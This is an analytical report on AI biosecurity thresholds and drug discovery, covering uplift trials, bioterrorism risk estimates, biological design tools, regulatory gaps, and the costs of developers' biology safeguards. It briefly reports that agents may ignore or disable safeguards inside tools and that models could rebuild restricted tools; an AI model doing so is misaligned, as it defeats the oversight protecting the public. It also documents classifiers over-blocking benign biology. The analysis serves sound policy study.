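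Sceptics reply that building a weapon takes more than knowledge. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book *Barriers to Bioweapons* attributes the failures of past weapons programmes partly to problems of expertise and organisation, even in well-funded states. Specialists have to work together for a long time, pass on what they learn and adapt their methods to local conditions. A chatbot may explain a procedure perfectly without providing a team, a supplier or a place to work. On this view, a model that doubles a novice's knowledge may barely change the chance of an attack.

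Anthropic answers that materials are less of an obstacle than they were, because supplies have become cheaper and more standardised. It also thinks a model can pass on some of the know-how that people once had to learn from a colleague. Neither reply addresses the need to organise a long project in secret. The Active Site trial can't settle that part of the dispute, since it removed the problem of materials and had people work alone on assigned tasks.

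The two sides disagree most about how much expert judgement matters. If a novice can succeed by following good instructions and correcting familiar mistakes, current models may already supply most of what the novice lacks. If the project will eventually run into a problem that nobody has written down, the novice needs a model with real scientific judgement, which is a much more demanding requirement. SecureBio, whose scientists wrote the case against the tacit knowledge barrier, offers no weapon-relevant evidence from actual attacks. Nor does anyone else, so both sides rely on indirect evidence.

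### From test results to an estimate of risk

A developer couldn't determine how much more likely an attack had become from uplift alone, even if uplift were measured perfectly. Righetti (2025) tried to estimate that increase in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, written for GovAI, a non-profit that studies AI policy. The estimate covers only individuals or very small groups who try to cause an epidemic, not states.

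Righetti's model starts with the number of people at various levels of training and estimates what share of them could do the laboratory work and what share the authorities would stop. It then estimates how many of the rest would try in a given year, how often an attempt would start an epidemic, and how many people would die. These numbers come from past cases, comparisons with other kinds of event, and expert judgement.

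In the main scenario, AI enables an extra 10% of people with science degrees to do the laboratory work and helps them produce attack plans that experts consider satisfactory. Without new safeguards, the number of people able to carry out an attack rises from about 89,000 to 981,000, and the annual chance of an epidemic from such an attack rises from 0.15% to 1.0%. That amounts to about 12,000 more expected deaths a year, or roughly $100 billion in damage, which is the level of severe harm in OpenAI's framework.

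Six subject experts and five forecasters reviewed the work and gave somewhat lower figures; their median rose from 0.1% to 0.6%. All of the estimates were very uncertain. Righetti's 90% range for the scenario with AI runs from 0.15% to 13%, so its lower end is no higher than the central estimate without AI. Much of the uncertainty is about how many people would ever try, which no test of a chatbot can measure.

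Righetti also helped run the Active Site trial, which allows a rough comparison. The trial's best estimate was a slight fall in the share of people who completed the core tasks, far from a rise of 10 percentage points. But the statistical uncertainty was wide enough that a rise of about that size remained just possible. The models of mid-2025 probably didn't meet the scenario's conditions, and the trial provides little evidence about whether later models do.

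Forecasters also expect risk to grow more slowly than uplift. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, they predicted that if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift, the chance of a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as high. Their risk forecasts moved closer together after they saw the trial's results and one another's answers.

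### What novices need and what biologists buy

The first premise of the contrast claim is that few paying customers need the abilities described by the biological thresholds. This is hard to defend for troubleshooting. Ordinary laboratories use the same skills every day, so Active Site could study a dangerous ability with harmless tasks.

OpenAI sells help with laboratory work and also tests it as a possible danger. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Rosalind-5.5* (2026) lists help with real laboratory work among the improvements in its life sciences model. OpenAI introduced published prices for the model in October. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) includes laboratory troubleshooting among its tests for biological and chemical risk. OpenAI reported that, in an earlier experiment, GPT-5 had made a routine laboratory procedure 79 times more efficient. Any company that runs the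 procedure often would want that kind of help.

Still, a professional doesn't need the elementary explanations and weapon instructions that a novice attacker needs. Both want help with general techniques and failed experiments, and a filter that targets only requests about known weapons would leave most of that help available.

The premise therefore depends partly on how much general laboratory help improves a novice's abilities. If the gain is as modest as Active Site's best estimate, a developer can leave this help available and block only what relates to weapons, with little effect on its customers. If the more accurate models of late 2026 turn out to help novices much more, the developer may also have to restrict ordinary troubleshooting or check who is asking for it.

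For the expert threshold, generating new ideas matters more than basic laboratory help. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes two experts in pandemic science who found GPT-6.2 Astra weak at combining known biology into new threats. Anthropic had found a similar weakness in Mythos 5.1. Drug companies would like models to get better at combining known biology into new ideas.

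## What specialised biological design tools do in drug research

One premise of the contrast claim is that drug discovery relies on specialised tools, which thresholds for general models do not restrict. A chatbot can explain what a protein does, but a chemist may need to calculate how tightly a compound will bind to it. Biological design tools do this kind of calculation, and drug companies use four main families of these tools.

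| Family | What goes in | What comes out | Use in drug research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure prediction | A protein's sequence, often with a possible drug | A three-dimensional model of the protein, or of the two together | Seeing where a drug could attach to its target |
| Protein design | A desired shape or function, or part of a protein | A new protein | Antibodies, enzymes and other protein medicines |
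| Small-molecule generation and property prediction | Desired properties, or a compound's structure | Candidate compounds, or estimates of how a compound will behave | Choosing which compounds to make and test |
| Genome models | A stretch of DNA | The likely effects of changing it, or new DNA | Choosing targets and developing gene therapies |

### Proteins, small molecules and genomes

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and many drugs work by fitting into part of that shape. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts the shape from the chain, an advance that won its makers a Nobel Prize. AlphaFold 3 also predicts how a protein fits together with other molecules, including potential drugs. Chemists then want to know how strongly a compound binds, which they usually estimate with slow physics simulations. Boltz-2, an open model that scientists at the Massachusetts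 Institute of Technology released in 2025, can predict binding strength as well as structure.

In February 2026, Isomorphic Labs, a drug discovery company that grew out of DeepMind, announced a drug design engine called IsoDDE. It predicts binding strength better than either Boltz-2 or the physics simulations, according to Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI*. It also leads at predicting how antibodies attach to their targets, and it works well on molecules very different from those in its training data. Mohammed AlQuraishi, a computational biologist at Columbia University, called handling such unfamiliar molecules "the really hard problem". This ability matters commercially because drug companies are often looking for molecules unlike the known ones.

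Isomorphic published a 27-page report on IsoDDE's results but has no plans to reveal how the system works. It has drug development deals with Johnson & Johnson, Eli Lilly and Novartis, and builds separate versions of IsoDDE for work with its partners. Isomorphic's lead may not last. Gabriele Corso, who helped develop Boltz-2, told Scientific American that his own team was making similar gains with public data, so private data probably wasn't essential to IsoDDE's performance.

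Protein design tools work in the opposite direction from structure prediction. A scientist specifies what the protein should do or what it should attach to, and the tool proposes a protein. Chan and colleagues report that AlphaProteo, another DeepMind tool, designed proteins that bound to seven targets 3 to 300 times as strongly as proteins from earlier methods. ESM3, from the company EvolutionaryScale, accepts any combination of a protein's sequence, structure and function and fills in the rest. It produced a working fluorescent protein that shared only 58% of its sequence with the closest known one.

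Drug companies will pay a lot for designs like these. In April 2026, Lilly signed a deal with Profluent for AI-designed recombinases, enzymes that can rearrange DNA, with up to $2.25 billion in milestone payments, according to *This week in AIxBio (April 30, 2026)*. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (2026) described the tools' progress that spring as steady and incremental, and gave the new protein design model RFdiffusion3 as an example.

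Most pills contain small molecules, which are much simpler than proteins. A generator proposes compounds that might have the properties a chemist wants, and a property predictor estimates how each compound will behave in the body. Chemists can then discard many poor candidates without making them. In a 2022 paper on the dual use of AI in drug discovery, Fabio Urbina and colleagues concluded that a drug discovery tool could also propose plausible new toxic chemicals that might serve as weapons, according to Sandbrink's *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023). The finding concerns chemical rather than biological weapons, and someone would still have to be able to make and use a proposed compound. But it showed that a tool built for medicine could be dual-use even without a chatbot.

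Genome models learn patterns in DNA. Evo 2's developers trained it on about nine trillion base pairs, the units of DNA, from every domain of life, but left out viruses known to infect humans. DeepMind's AlphaGenome predicts how changes in DNA affect the way genes work. A drug company can use such predictions to judge whether a genetic variant contributes to a disease, and so whether the gene involved would make a good drug target. Genome models can also write DNA. Researchers used Evo and Evo 2 to produce complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the viruses worked. Chan and colleagues note, however, that Evo 2's longer sequences still lack some of the organisation of natural genomes.

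### How design tools differ from general models

Much of the biological data that design tools need is public, but drug companies also hold large private collections. Isomorphic tried to obtain some of this private data for IsoDDE, and a scientist at Takeda Pharmaceuticals said outsiders can't tell how much difference it made. A company with good private data can have a better tool than its competitors, even if they all use similar software.

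Design tools usually need much less computing power to train than general models. The largest version of ESM3, one of the biggest biological models, took about 10^24 operations (individual calculations) to train, according to Hopkins (2025) in *Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe’s AI Law*. European law presumes that a general model poses a systemic risk only above 10^25 operations. Halstead notes in *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* that even leading design tools are relatively cheap to develop, so research groups in many countries can build them.

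Using the tools well takes more skill than using a chatbot. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) explains that a user may have to choose the right tool, prepare data for it, write custom code, interpret technical results and connect several tools. That requires knowledge of both biology and computing. Halstead thought in 2024 that novices were unlikely to be able to do this work alone, although general models can increasingly do parts of it for them.

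Developers also share design tools much more freely. Biologists normally publish their models so that others can check and improve them, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that most biological tools have open weights. Anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, can run it privately. The developer can't withdraw the model, monitor its use or stop someone removing its safeguards. The report also cites a survey of 375 tools that found safeguards in only 3%.

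The most commercially valuable tools are less open. NTI reports that drug companies guard their data and the tools they build from it. Anyone can use a version of AlphaFold 3 through DeepMind's online service, but only academics and others with a non-commercial affiliation can download the weights. EvolutionaryScale lets academics download a small version of ESM3 and offers the larger ones through a service it controls. These restrictions protect business interests as well as security.

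Some large drug companies have responded by supporting open alternatives. The biosecurity newsletter writer mattsbiodefense (2026) reports in *Five Things* that Bristol Myers Squibb, Novo Nordisk, Bayer, Roche and UCB back OpenFold3, an open-source successor to AlphaFold. The industry therefore uses both open and closed tools, and a limit on open release would affect some of its biggest companies as well as universities.

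### More attackers or worse attacks

Sandbrink's 2023 article introduced the term "biological design tool" and separated two ways AI could make biological weapons more dangerous. AI could widen access, so that more people could cause harm that a few experts can already cause, or it could raise the ceiling, making the worst attack anyone could carry out more harmful. Sandbrink associated chatbots mainly with wider access and design tools mainly with a higher ceiling.

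A chatbot mostly explains existing knowledge, which helps people who don't have it. A biological design tool can produce something that no expert has made before, but the user needs considerable skill to ask for the right thing and physically make the result. Its benefits therefore go first to capable groups, including states.

Developers make a similar distinction between novice and expert thresholds. A limit meant to keep the ceiling low would therefore overlap with drug research much as the expert threshold does, but a limit on access could exempt qualified scientists.

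Sandbrink didn't expect the division to last. If a tool's designs worked without laboratory testing, less skilled people could use them, and language models trained further on biological data might become the best design tools. The division has already blurred. Frontier Model Forum mentions a 2025 model that generated a new hypothesis about how cancer cells behave. Google built it from Gemma, its family of open general models. The Belfer Center thinks the most immediate danger from open biological tools, as from chatbots, is that they lower barriers.

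There is little evidence that current tools have raised the ceiling of potential harm. The US National Academies' report *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) found that biological models still had limited ability to predict how pathogens cause disease. Chan and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that no published study had shown AI designing a new human pathogen that experiments then confirmed. They also warned against treating every new sequence as dangerous, because a sequence unlike anything in nature can still be harmless. The viruses that researchers made with Evo infect only bacteria and resemble a well-known natural virus.

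A tool could still increase the danger by helping with only part of an attack. Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026), in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, divided a biological attack into seven steps and judged that ESM3 could make four of them easier. They argue that making several steps easier raises the chance that the whole attack succeeds. They also cite Peppin and colleagues, who take the opposing view that today's biological tools are highly capable but unlikely to add much to the real-world risk. Qureshi's team based its ratings on ESM3's documentation and its own judgement and did no experiments, so the ratings show how a tool might help but don't measure how much.

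### The Global Risk Index

The broadest attempt to rate these tools is the Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools, which the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, and RAND Europe published in September 2025. According to *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026), the researchers defined eight categories of tool, found 1,131 tools (slightly more than the count Chan and colleagues cite) and selected 57 of the most advanced for detailed assessment. They rated each tool on whether it had abilities that someone could misuse, how mature it was and how easily people could get it, then combined these ratings into a single score.

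RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* rated 13 of the 57 tools Red, meaning that the researchers recommended action, and 15 Amber, meaning that the tools should be examined case by case. The remaining 29, about half, needed no immediate action. Eight of the 13 Red tools were fully open. Chan and colleagues report that the Index found no correlation between a tool's potential for misuse and its accessibility, which suggests that developers hadn't generally been more careful with the more dangerous tools.

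The researchers deliberately chose advanced tools with a range of uses, so the share of Reds, almost a quarter in their sample, may be much lower among the other thousand or so tools. A Red rating doesn't prove that a tool can help someone build a weapon. Zakaria presents the ratings as a way to decide which tools need closer testing, and recommends testing the most concerning ones urgently.

The eight categories include protein engineering, small molecules, vaccine design and the viral vectors that deliver gene therapies, all everyday subjects in drug research. Manlangit, Hau Sorensen and colleagues point out in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* that the Index doesn't disclose which tools it assessed. Outsiders therefore can't use it to work out how many of the Red tools drug companies depend on, or how far a limit on high-risk tools would cover tools in commercial use.

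The ratings will also go out of date quickly. Most of the 57 tools had appeared in the 18 months before the research. RAND is building an observatory to assess new tools as they emerge and a calculator to help developers estimate the risk of their own tools.

### Do existing thresholds reach design tools?

The thresholds in developers' safety frameworks bind only the companies that adopt them. Anthropic and OpenAI mostly make general models, while universities, start-ups and drug companies make most design tools. Google is an exception, because it owns both Gemini and the AlphaFold family. *Our approach to bioresilience* (2026), by Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs, describes a process of threat modelling, evaluation, mitigation and monitoring for models "like Gemini". The two companies also say they give trusted partners access to their systems, but they set out no separate capability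 threshold for AlphaFold or IsoDDE.

Tests designed for chatbots would be hard to transfer to biological design tools. Experts can check whether a chatbot will reveal dangerous facts that they already know. But a comparable test of a design tool might create dangerous knowledge that nobody had before, and the testers might need to make the product to find out whether the design worked. Halstead therefore recommends that governments begin by reviewing published research for signs of dangerous abilities.

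Governments have relied more on computing thresholds, which are easier to check. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations (*Beyond Training*, 2026). For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the order set a threshold of 10^23, a thousand times lower. Developers of models above it had to tell the government about their plans and how they were managing the risks, including theft, but the order didn't stop them from releasing the models.

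Without the lower threshold, the order would not have covered any of the biological models. ESM3's largest version used about ten times the biological threshold, but only a hundredth of the general one. Even with the biological threshold set at 10^23, Halstead could find only three publicly known models above it in 2024: ESM3, xTrimoPGLM-100B and Galactica. Since the rule only required reporting, it can have hindered drug discovery only slightly.

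It might not have caught the most dangerous tools either. More computing power usually makes a chatbot more capable, but the relationship is weaker for design tools because they do such different things. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) adds that smaller models sometimes match larger ones, and that a developer could avoid the biological definition by changing the proportion of biological data in the training set.

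President Trump's administration revoked the order in January 2025, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes. Manlangit and colleagues found that no equivalent biosecurity rule replaced it. In July 2026, the US health department published a policy against dangerous gain-of-function research, which can make pathogens more harmful. According to mattsbiodefense, the policy exempts purely computational work to design new biological agents, unless it involves an "entity of concern". In other cases, its restrictions therefore apply only once laboratory work begins, after the computational design is finished.

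Design tools also seem to fall outside the European Union's AI Act, for a different reason. The European Commission's guidelines normally treat a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 operations to train and can generate language, or can turn text into images or video. Only a general-purpose model can be classed as posing a systemic risk, in which case its developer must assess and reduce the danger of misuse. ESM3 is well over the computing threshold, but it generates proteins rather than language, images or video.

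Hopkins, an adviser at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, argues that the Commission could decide that protein sequences are a language, or that ESM3 does enough different tasks to count as general-purpose. Qureshi and colleagues think the guidelines clearly mean human language. The guidelines exclude models of weather and physical systems, for example, and ESM3 looks more like those than like a chatbot. But the Act lists biological sequences among the types of data to consider when judging systemic risk. The Commission could use this to designate ESM3 as a systemic risk if it first accepted the model as general-purpose, and it could rewrite its guidelines without new legislation. Qureshi and colleagues conclude that the Act doesn't meaningfully regulate ESM3 at present.

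### Should the gap stay open?

The gap is convenient for drug companies because a chemist who runs Boltz-2 on a company's own computers faces no safety classifier and needs no approval from an AI developer. Halstead expects any attempt to reduce misuse of these tools to interfere somewhat with legitimate work, so leaving them alone does avoid some disruption.

*From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) proposes a British regulator for the most advanced AI development, and separately recommends defensive measures against the risks from design tools. One such defence is for companies that make DNA to order to check what their customers ask for. Sandbrink and Halstead both support making these checks mandatory. The checks would apply whichever tool produced the design, and drug companies could still use the tool.

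Hopkins sees the gap as a failure because Europe regulates models that might help more people attempt an attack but ignores those that might make an attack far more deadly. Hopkins answers critics who fear the rules would hinder beneficial research by arguing that only the most powerful models would face the strictest rules and that the Act exempts academic work. The exemption helps drug companies less, since it covers only models developed solely for scientific research.

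The burden of closing the gap would depend on what the rules required. Qureshi and colleagues say a typical measure would be to restrict who can use the model. That would change little for IsoDDE, which Isomorphic already limits to itself and a few large partners whose identities are easy to check. It would affect developers of open tools much more, along with the universities and small companies that can't afford to build their own.

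NTI tries to limit this burden by sorting tools into four levels of risk. Many tools pose little danger, and developers could release the least risky ones to everyone. At the higher levels, users would have to show a legitimate purpose, but the checks could be lighter if they used the tool through a monitored online service instead of downloading it. Such a service might not suit a drug company that wants to keep its unpublished molecules secret or retrain the tool on its own data.

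New rules would also come too late for the eight fully open tools that the Index rated Red, because anyone who has already copied them would still have them. Restrictions could reduce the risk only from later and better models. The argument for acting now is that those models may be much more capable, and that developers will probably release many of them openly too. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) reports that RAND called in August for protecting biological tools and datasets, including those behind some of the most exciting medical advances.

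The premise that thresholds on general models leave specialised tools alone is therefore largely correct as a description of the rules in late 2026. But it shows only that limits on general models may do little harm to drug discovery, which is less than the contrast claim needs. The harm may be small partly because the limits don't cover the tools that could do most to make more harmful weapons possible. An agreement that covered those tools would give more protection against new weapons, but it would do more harm to drug discovery, and the extent of that harm is very hard to estimate while the Red tools remain unnamed.

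## General models that operate biological design tools

A limit on a general model can disrupt a drug company's use of biological design tools that no threshold mentions, if the company comes to rely on the model to operate them. The third premise of the contrast claim is that the general model and the design tool are separate products, so a limit on one doesn't affect the other. That was a fair description when scientists had to prepare the data, run the tool and interpret the output without help. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both released software in which a general model does much of this work.

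### How a general model runs the tools

Anthropic's *Claude Science, an AI workbench for scientists, is now available* (2026) describes an app built around agents, general models that can plan and carry out a series of actions with software. A scientist asks a question in ordinary language, and a coordinating agent chooses from more than 60 ready-made skills and connections. It can use tools including Evo 2, Boltz-2 and OpenFold3, and can pass parts of the job to other agents. It drafts a plan, writes the code, sends the job to the laboratory's own computers or to rented ones, and collects the results. Another agent checks the citations and calculations.

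Manifold Bio, which designs medicines that home in on particular organs, used the app to choose targets for its latest experiments. Claude gathered evidence on each target's suitability and safety, then ranked the targets by criteria Manifold had learned from its private data. Stephen Francis, an epidemiologist who studies brain tumours, said the app let his group do comprehensive genetic analyses in about a tenth of the usual time. His group checked the results independently. Anthropic chose these examples for a product launch, so other users may gain less.

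OpenAI offers two life sciences plugins for Codex, its coding agent. *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind* demonstrates them with a scientist examining tumour DNA from blood samples. One plugin analyses the records and flags a cancer mutation. The other finds published evidence on drugs that target the mutation and on how tumours resist them. The scientist can then inspect a three-dimensional model of where a drug attaches, and the system proposes what to investigate next.

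Any Codex user can install the plugins, but only approved organisations can run them with GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's life sciences model. OpenAI's *Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs* describes a workbench that lets the model coordinate specialised tools. Drug companies seem to want models that can use such tools. Mishal Patel of Novo Nordisk, which uses GPT-Rosalind, said that AI models must be "connected to validated tools" to be of meaningful value to researchers.

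Claude Science can keep large datasets on a laboratory's own computers, but it sends Claude the context for each step. Anthropic's safety classifiers could therefore stop a step that involves a toxin, even though Boltz-2 itself would have run it. The scientist could still run Boltz-2 by hand, so the company would lose only the labour that Claude would have saved. That loss matters less to a firm with a team of computational chemists than to a small laboratory with none.

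### Extra biology training for a general model

Developers can also make the general model itself better at biology. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a version of GPT-5.5 that OpenAI trained further on life sciences data. OpenAI trained it to answer sophisticated biology questions rather than refuse them, though it still refuses malicious requests. OpenAI relies mainly on vetted access to prevent misuse. It rated the model High but not Critical for biological and chemical risk, and had treated GPT-5.5 as High too.

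The system card has one set of tests for useful abilities and another for dangerous ones. Higher scores mean greater ability in both.

| Test | Purpose | GPT-Rosalind-5.5 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicinal chemistry | Useful | 27.5% | 25.1% |
| Genomics analysis | Useful | 21.6% | 20.4% |
| Applied life sciences research | Useful | 63.4% | 58.8% |
| Help with laboratory work | Useful | 63.2% | 55.8% |
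| Troubleshooting published procedures | Risk | 36.4% | 37.3% |
| Troubleshooting unpublished procedures | Risk | 53.3% | 44.1% |
| Knowledge relevant to biological threats | Risk | 81.1% | 78.3% |
| Virology troubleshooting | Risk | 51.2% | 53.7% |
| Predicting which proteins bind | Risk | 3.1% | 0.4% |
| DNA design | Risk | 13.6% | 13.8% |

GPT-Rosalind-5.5's largest gain among the useful tests and its largest among the risk tests involved much the same skill. It improved by 7.4 percentage points on the useful test of laboratory work, which includes troubleshooting, and by 9.2 points on the risk test that uses unpublished procedures. OpenAI hadn't trained the model specifically on virology or on creating biological threats, but training meant to help scientists still improved an ability that OpenAI tracks as a possible danger.

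The other risk scores changed much less, and the virology troubleshooting score fell slightly. A developer may therefore have some control over which abilities it improves, although the card gives no margins of error and the smaller differences may be due to chance. The card's text says that GPT-Rosalind-5.5 matched or beat GPT-5.5 on every risk test except virology, but its tables also show the new model scoring slightly lower on published procedures and DNA design.

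OpenAI also tested GPT-5.5 Pro, which uses roughly ten times as much computing power to produce an answer. It did not have the extra biology training, but it scored 55.3% on virology troubleshooting, higher than either of the other models. A rule that applied only to models sold for the life sciences would miss gains of this kind.

On the useful side, drug chemistry improved by only 2.4 points on a test that OpenAI's *Can AI help scientists identify promising drug candidates?* later introduced publicly as MedChemBench. In this test, models must read molecular structures, interpret experimental results and choose which compounds to test next. GPT-Rosalind led OpenAI's comparison on applied research, but Buntz (2026) points out in *OpenAI research and product leads detail GPT-Rosalind capabilities and benchmarks* that the ranking left out Anthropic's models.

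OpenAI published an addendum for the next version, GPT-Rosalind-6, on 30 October 2026. It kept the troubleshooting and knowledge tests but replaced the two design tests with four others, including one about the harmless virus used in gene therapy. The tests of useful capabilities no longer include a separate one for laboratory work, so troubleshooting is now named only among the risks.

### Where simple specialised methods still win

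GPT-Rosalind-5.5 did very badly on both of the original design tests. In the protein test, it had to identify which of five very similar proteins actually bound to a target. AlphaFold 2 had rated all five as likely to bind, and the model could examine their predicted structures and use a computer and a browser. Given four attempts, it succeeded in 3.1% of cases. OpenAI had set 50% as the level for concern, reasoning that a project with many steps will usually fail if one of them rarely works.

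Drug researchers face the same difficulty when a design tool gives them several promising candidates and most don't work. A general model that can run the tool but can't predict which candidates will work any better than the tool does saves researchers time, but they still have to do the experiments.

The DNA test compared GPT-Rosalind-5.5 with Ledidi, a simple method that anyone can use for free. The model won 13.6% of the time, far below the 80% that OpenAI would have considered significant. This supports the premise that researchers need specialised methods, but it is weaker evidence about whether they can do without a general model, because a model that can run Ledidi for a user can be useful without beating it.

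### How reliably models use the tools

In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (2026), Lee, Worland and colleagues at RAND tested the early stages of tool use by asking seven leading models which tool suited a task. Many scored around 80% when the question described a function, such as designing a protein. All of them did worse when they had to work out what a realistic research scenario required.

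The models were less dependable at running the tools. Lee and colleagues gave them basic tasks with ESM3 and one other tool, and most succeeded only some of the time. Many failures came from mishandling data or from mistakes in working unsupervised. More biological detail in the instructions didn't reliably help, so even an expert user might struggle to predict what would make an agent succeed. Lee and colleagues concluded that agents may make biological tools easier for non-experts to use. The tasks were too simple to show whether an agent could carry out a dangerous design project.

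The closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, often declined the riskier questions or a content filter blocked them, especially on tasks involving viral proteins. This is direct evidence against the third premise, because safeguards on general models were already interfering with the use of specialised tools. A vaccine company using one of these models could have met the same refusals. It could switch to an open model or run the tools itself, if it had the staff.

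Anthropic's own experiments suggest that an agent with good tools can do commercially valuable work. *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) reports a test in which Claude designed proteins to bind to 15 targets and succeeded with 14. This work has historically taken a specialist weeks or months per target. Depending on the setup, 22% to 35% of Claude's designs worked, compared with the 10% to 15% that Anthropic considers typical.

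Claude designed protein binders in Claude Science, and two outside companies tested them, according to pharmaphorum's *Claude Science outperforms experts in protein binder task*. When the models designed proteins for all 15 targets in a single session, 26.7% of Claude Mythos Preview's designs worked, compared with 22.6% for the less capable Opus 4.8. Opus succeeded and Mythos failed on one target, a protein that some anti-inflammatory drugs block. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* reports that Anthropic didn't know why. Laboratory tests confirmed none of the 90 designs for another target.

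The gap between the two models is small, so if a developer withholds its best model from biologists but lets them use the next one down, they may lose little on a task like this, where both models can use specialised tools. Other tasks may depend more on the general model's own judgement.

### The argument for assessing them together

The Frontier Model Forum argued in July 2026 that testing general models and biological tools separately can miss dangers that arise when someone combines them. Sandbrink had linked wider access mainly to chatbots and greater maximum harm mainly to design tools. But an agent can contribute to both, by operating a design tool for a novice or coordinating several for a skilled group.

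The Forum therefore wants evaluations to cover how well agents use tools and carry out multi-step work. It also wants developers to test whether an agent can rebuild a restricted-access tool from published papers. There are already signs of this ability. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that OpenAI's model, tested with OpenAI's biological content filters switched off, excelled at reproducing published biological AI tools and at running protein design work.

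OpenAI has also tested whether GPT-6.2 can invent new methods in computational biology. Turner quotes OpenAI's explanation that scientific creativity could lead to dangerous lines of research that are hard to anticipate. The tasks include predicting the properties of molecules and the stability of proteins, which drug companies do every day.

If developers follow the Forum's advice, a general model could reach a threshold partly because it uses tools well. The limit would then reflect danger more accurately, but it would also overlap more with commercial uses, since the same skill is a selling point of Claude Science. The Forum recognises that tools differ in risk, and it is mainly concerned with those that help design or modify biology rather than those that only analyse it.

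The Frontier Model Forum also proposes safeguards that involve the general model, citing experimental work suggesting that safeguards inside individual tools won't be enough because agents may ignore or disable them. It recommends that developers monitor an agent's whole sequence of actions, including the tools it uses and the data it opens, because a single question may reveal little. Drug companies with unpublished molecules to protect might find this more intrusive than a filter on individual questions.

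### General models that design proteins themselves

By November 2026, a general model could do part of a design tool's job. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* describes models that design protein structures and sequences with reasoning and ordinary code. In the first laboratory experiment, GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins meant to bind five targets. Specialised models then supplied the amino acid sequences and chose which candidates to test.

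Of the 322 designs tested, 35 (10.9%) bound to their targets, and every target had at least one success. The Chinese news outlet 凤凰网, in *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026), compares this with the 19% reported in the original paper on the specialised tool RFdiffusion. These were separate experiments, so the gap may partly reflect different conditions. GPT-6 models did better at redesigning existing proteins. In one test, 128 of 182 redesigned nanobodies (small relatives of antibodies) still bound to their targets.

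On a computer-based test of protein design, 43.7% of designs from OpenAI's newest internal model met the test's requirements, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion. GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion. Laboratory experiments haven't yet confirmed the internal model's lead. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that such tests are often of limited value because a better score may not make a model more useful in practice.

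Specialised models are also becoming more like general ones. *AMix-2* (2026), from researchers in Shanghai and at Tsinghua University, describes a language model that handles text and protein sequences together, so it can reason about biology and design proteins. Because such a model also works in human language, it would be harder than ESM3 to exclude from the European Union's definition of a general-purpose model. A legal limit on general models could then cover protein design without being reworded.

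Some companies still do valuable work without a leading general model. Isomorphic built its own system, IsoDDE. Retro Biosciences, which works on stem cells, partnered with OpenAI and used GPT-4b micro, a small protein model. OpenAI made it by training a scaled-down version of GPT-4o on protein sequences, biological text and protein structures (LLMBase, 2025). A limit on the strongest general models would not necessarily have prevented that project. But a small biotechnology company without its own system or such a partner may depend on a general model to make good use of the free tools.

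## What biological safeguards have cost researchers and drug companies

A small biotechnology company that relies on a general model is worse off when the developer blocks biology. The second premise of the contrast claim is that this loss can be temporary, because few enough customers need sensitive biology that developers can vet them. Anthropic and OpenAI both acted on this idea in 2026. Anthropic released a model to everyone with most biology blocked, then later began lifting the block for vetted scientists. OpenAI built a separate life sciences model and offered it only to approved customers.

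### Claude Fable 5 from launch to the current version

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. When its classifiers detected a request about biology or chemistry, they usually passed it to Claude Opus 4.8, the company's next most capable model, and told the user, a process Anthropic calls a fallback. Its earlier classifiers had blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. Anthropic doubted that this was still enough because well-resourced attackers might seek help with highly risky research and its models had become better at real scientific work.

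The same announcement described the capabilities biologists were missing. Using Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model, Anthropic's protein designers sped up parts of drug design about tenfold. In blind comparisons, the company's scientists preferred Mythos 5's molecular biology hypotheses to those of Opus-class models about 80% of the time. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reported a swift backlash from AI researchers once they learned of the rerouting.

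Anthropic had expected complaints. It said that an answer from Opus was far better than a refusal, and that waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months. That is a good reason for programmers to prefer the early release, but biologists gained little from it except the use of Fable for other work.

On 7 August, Anthropic replaced the filter. Its staff had rewritten the rules for what the classifier should block, describing harmless uses in detail, and retrained it on new examples. Anthropic reported that biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% in its tests. Patients, students and doctors benefited most, because Fable could now explain a blood test or help with clinical work. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the model still blocked dual-use work such as virology and toxicology.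 Those requests, along with molecular design, went to the newer Opus 5, so Fable remained unsuitable for drug development.

The 85% figure is therefore very weak evidence of the effect on drug companies. In September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* described it more narrowly, as a fall in blocks on harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. A chemist asking why a compound was toxic may have noticed no change.

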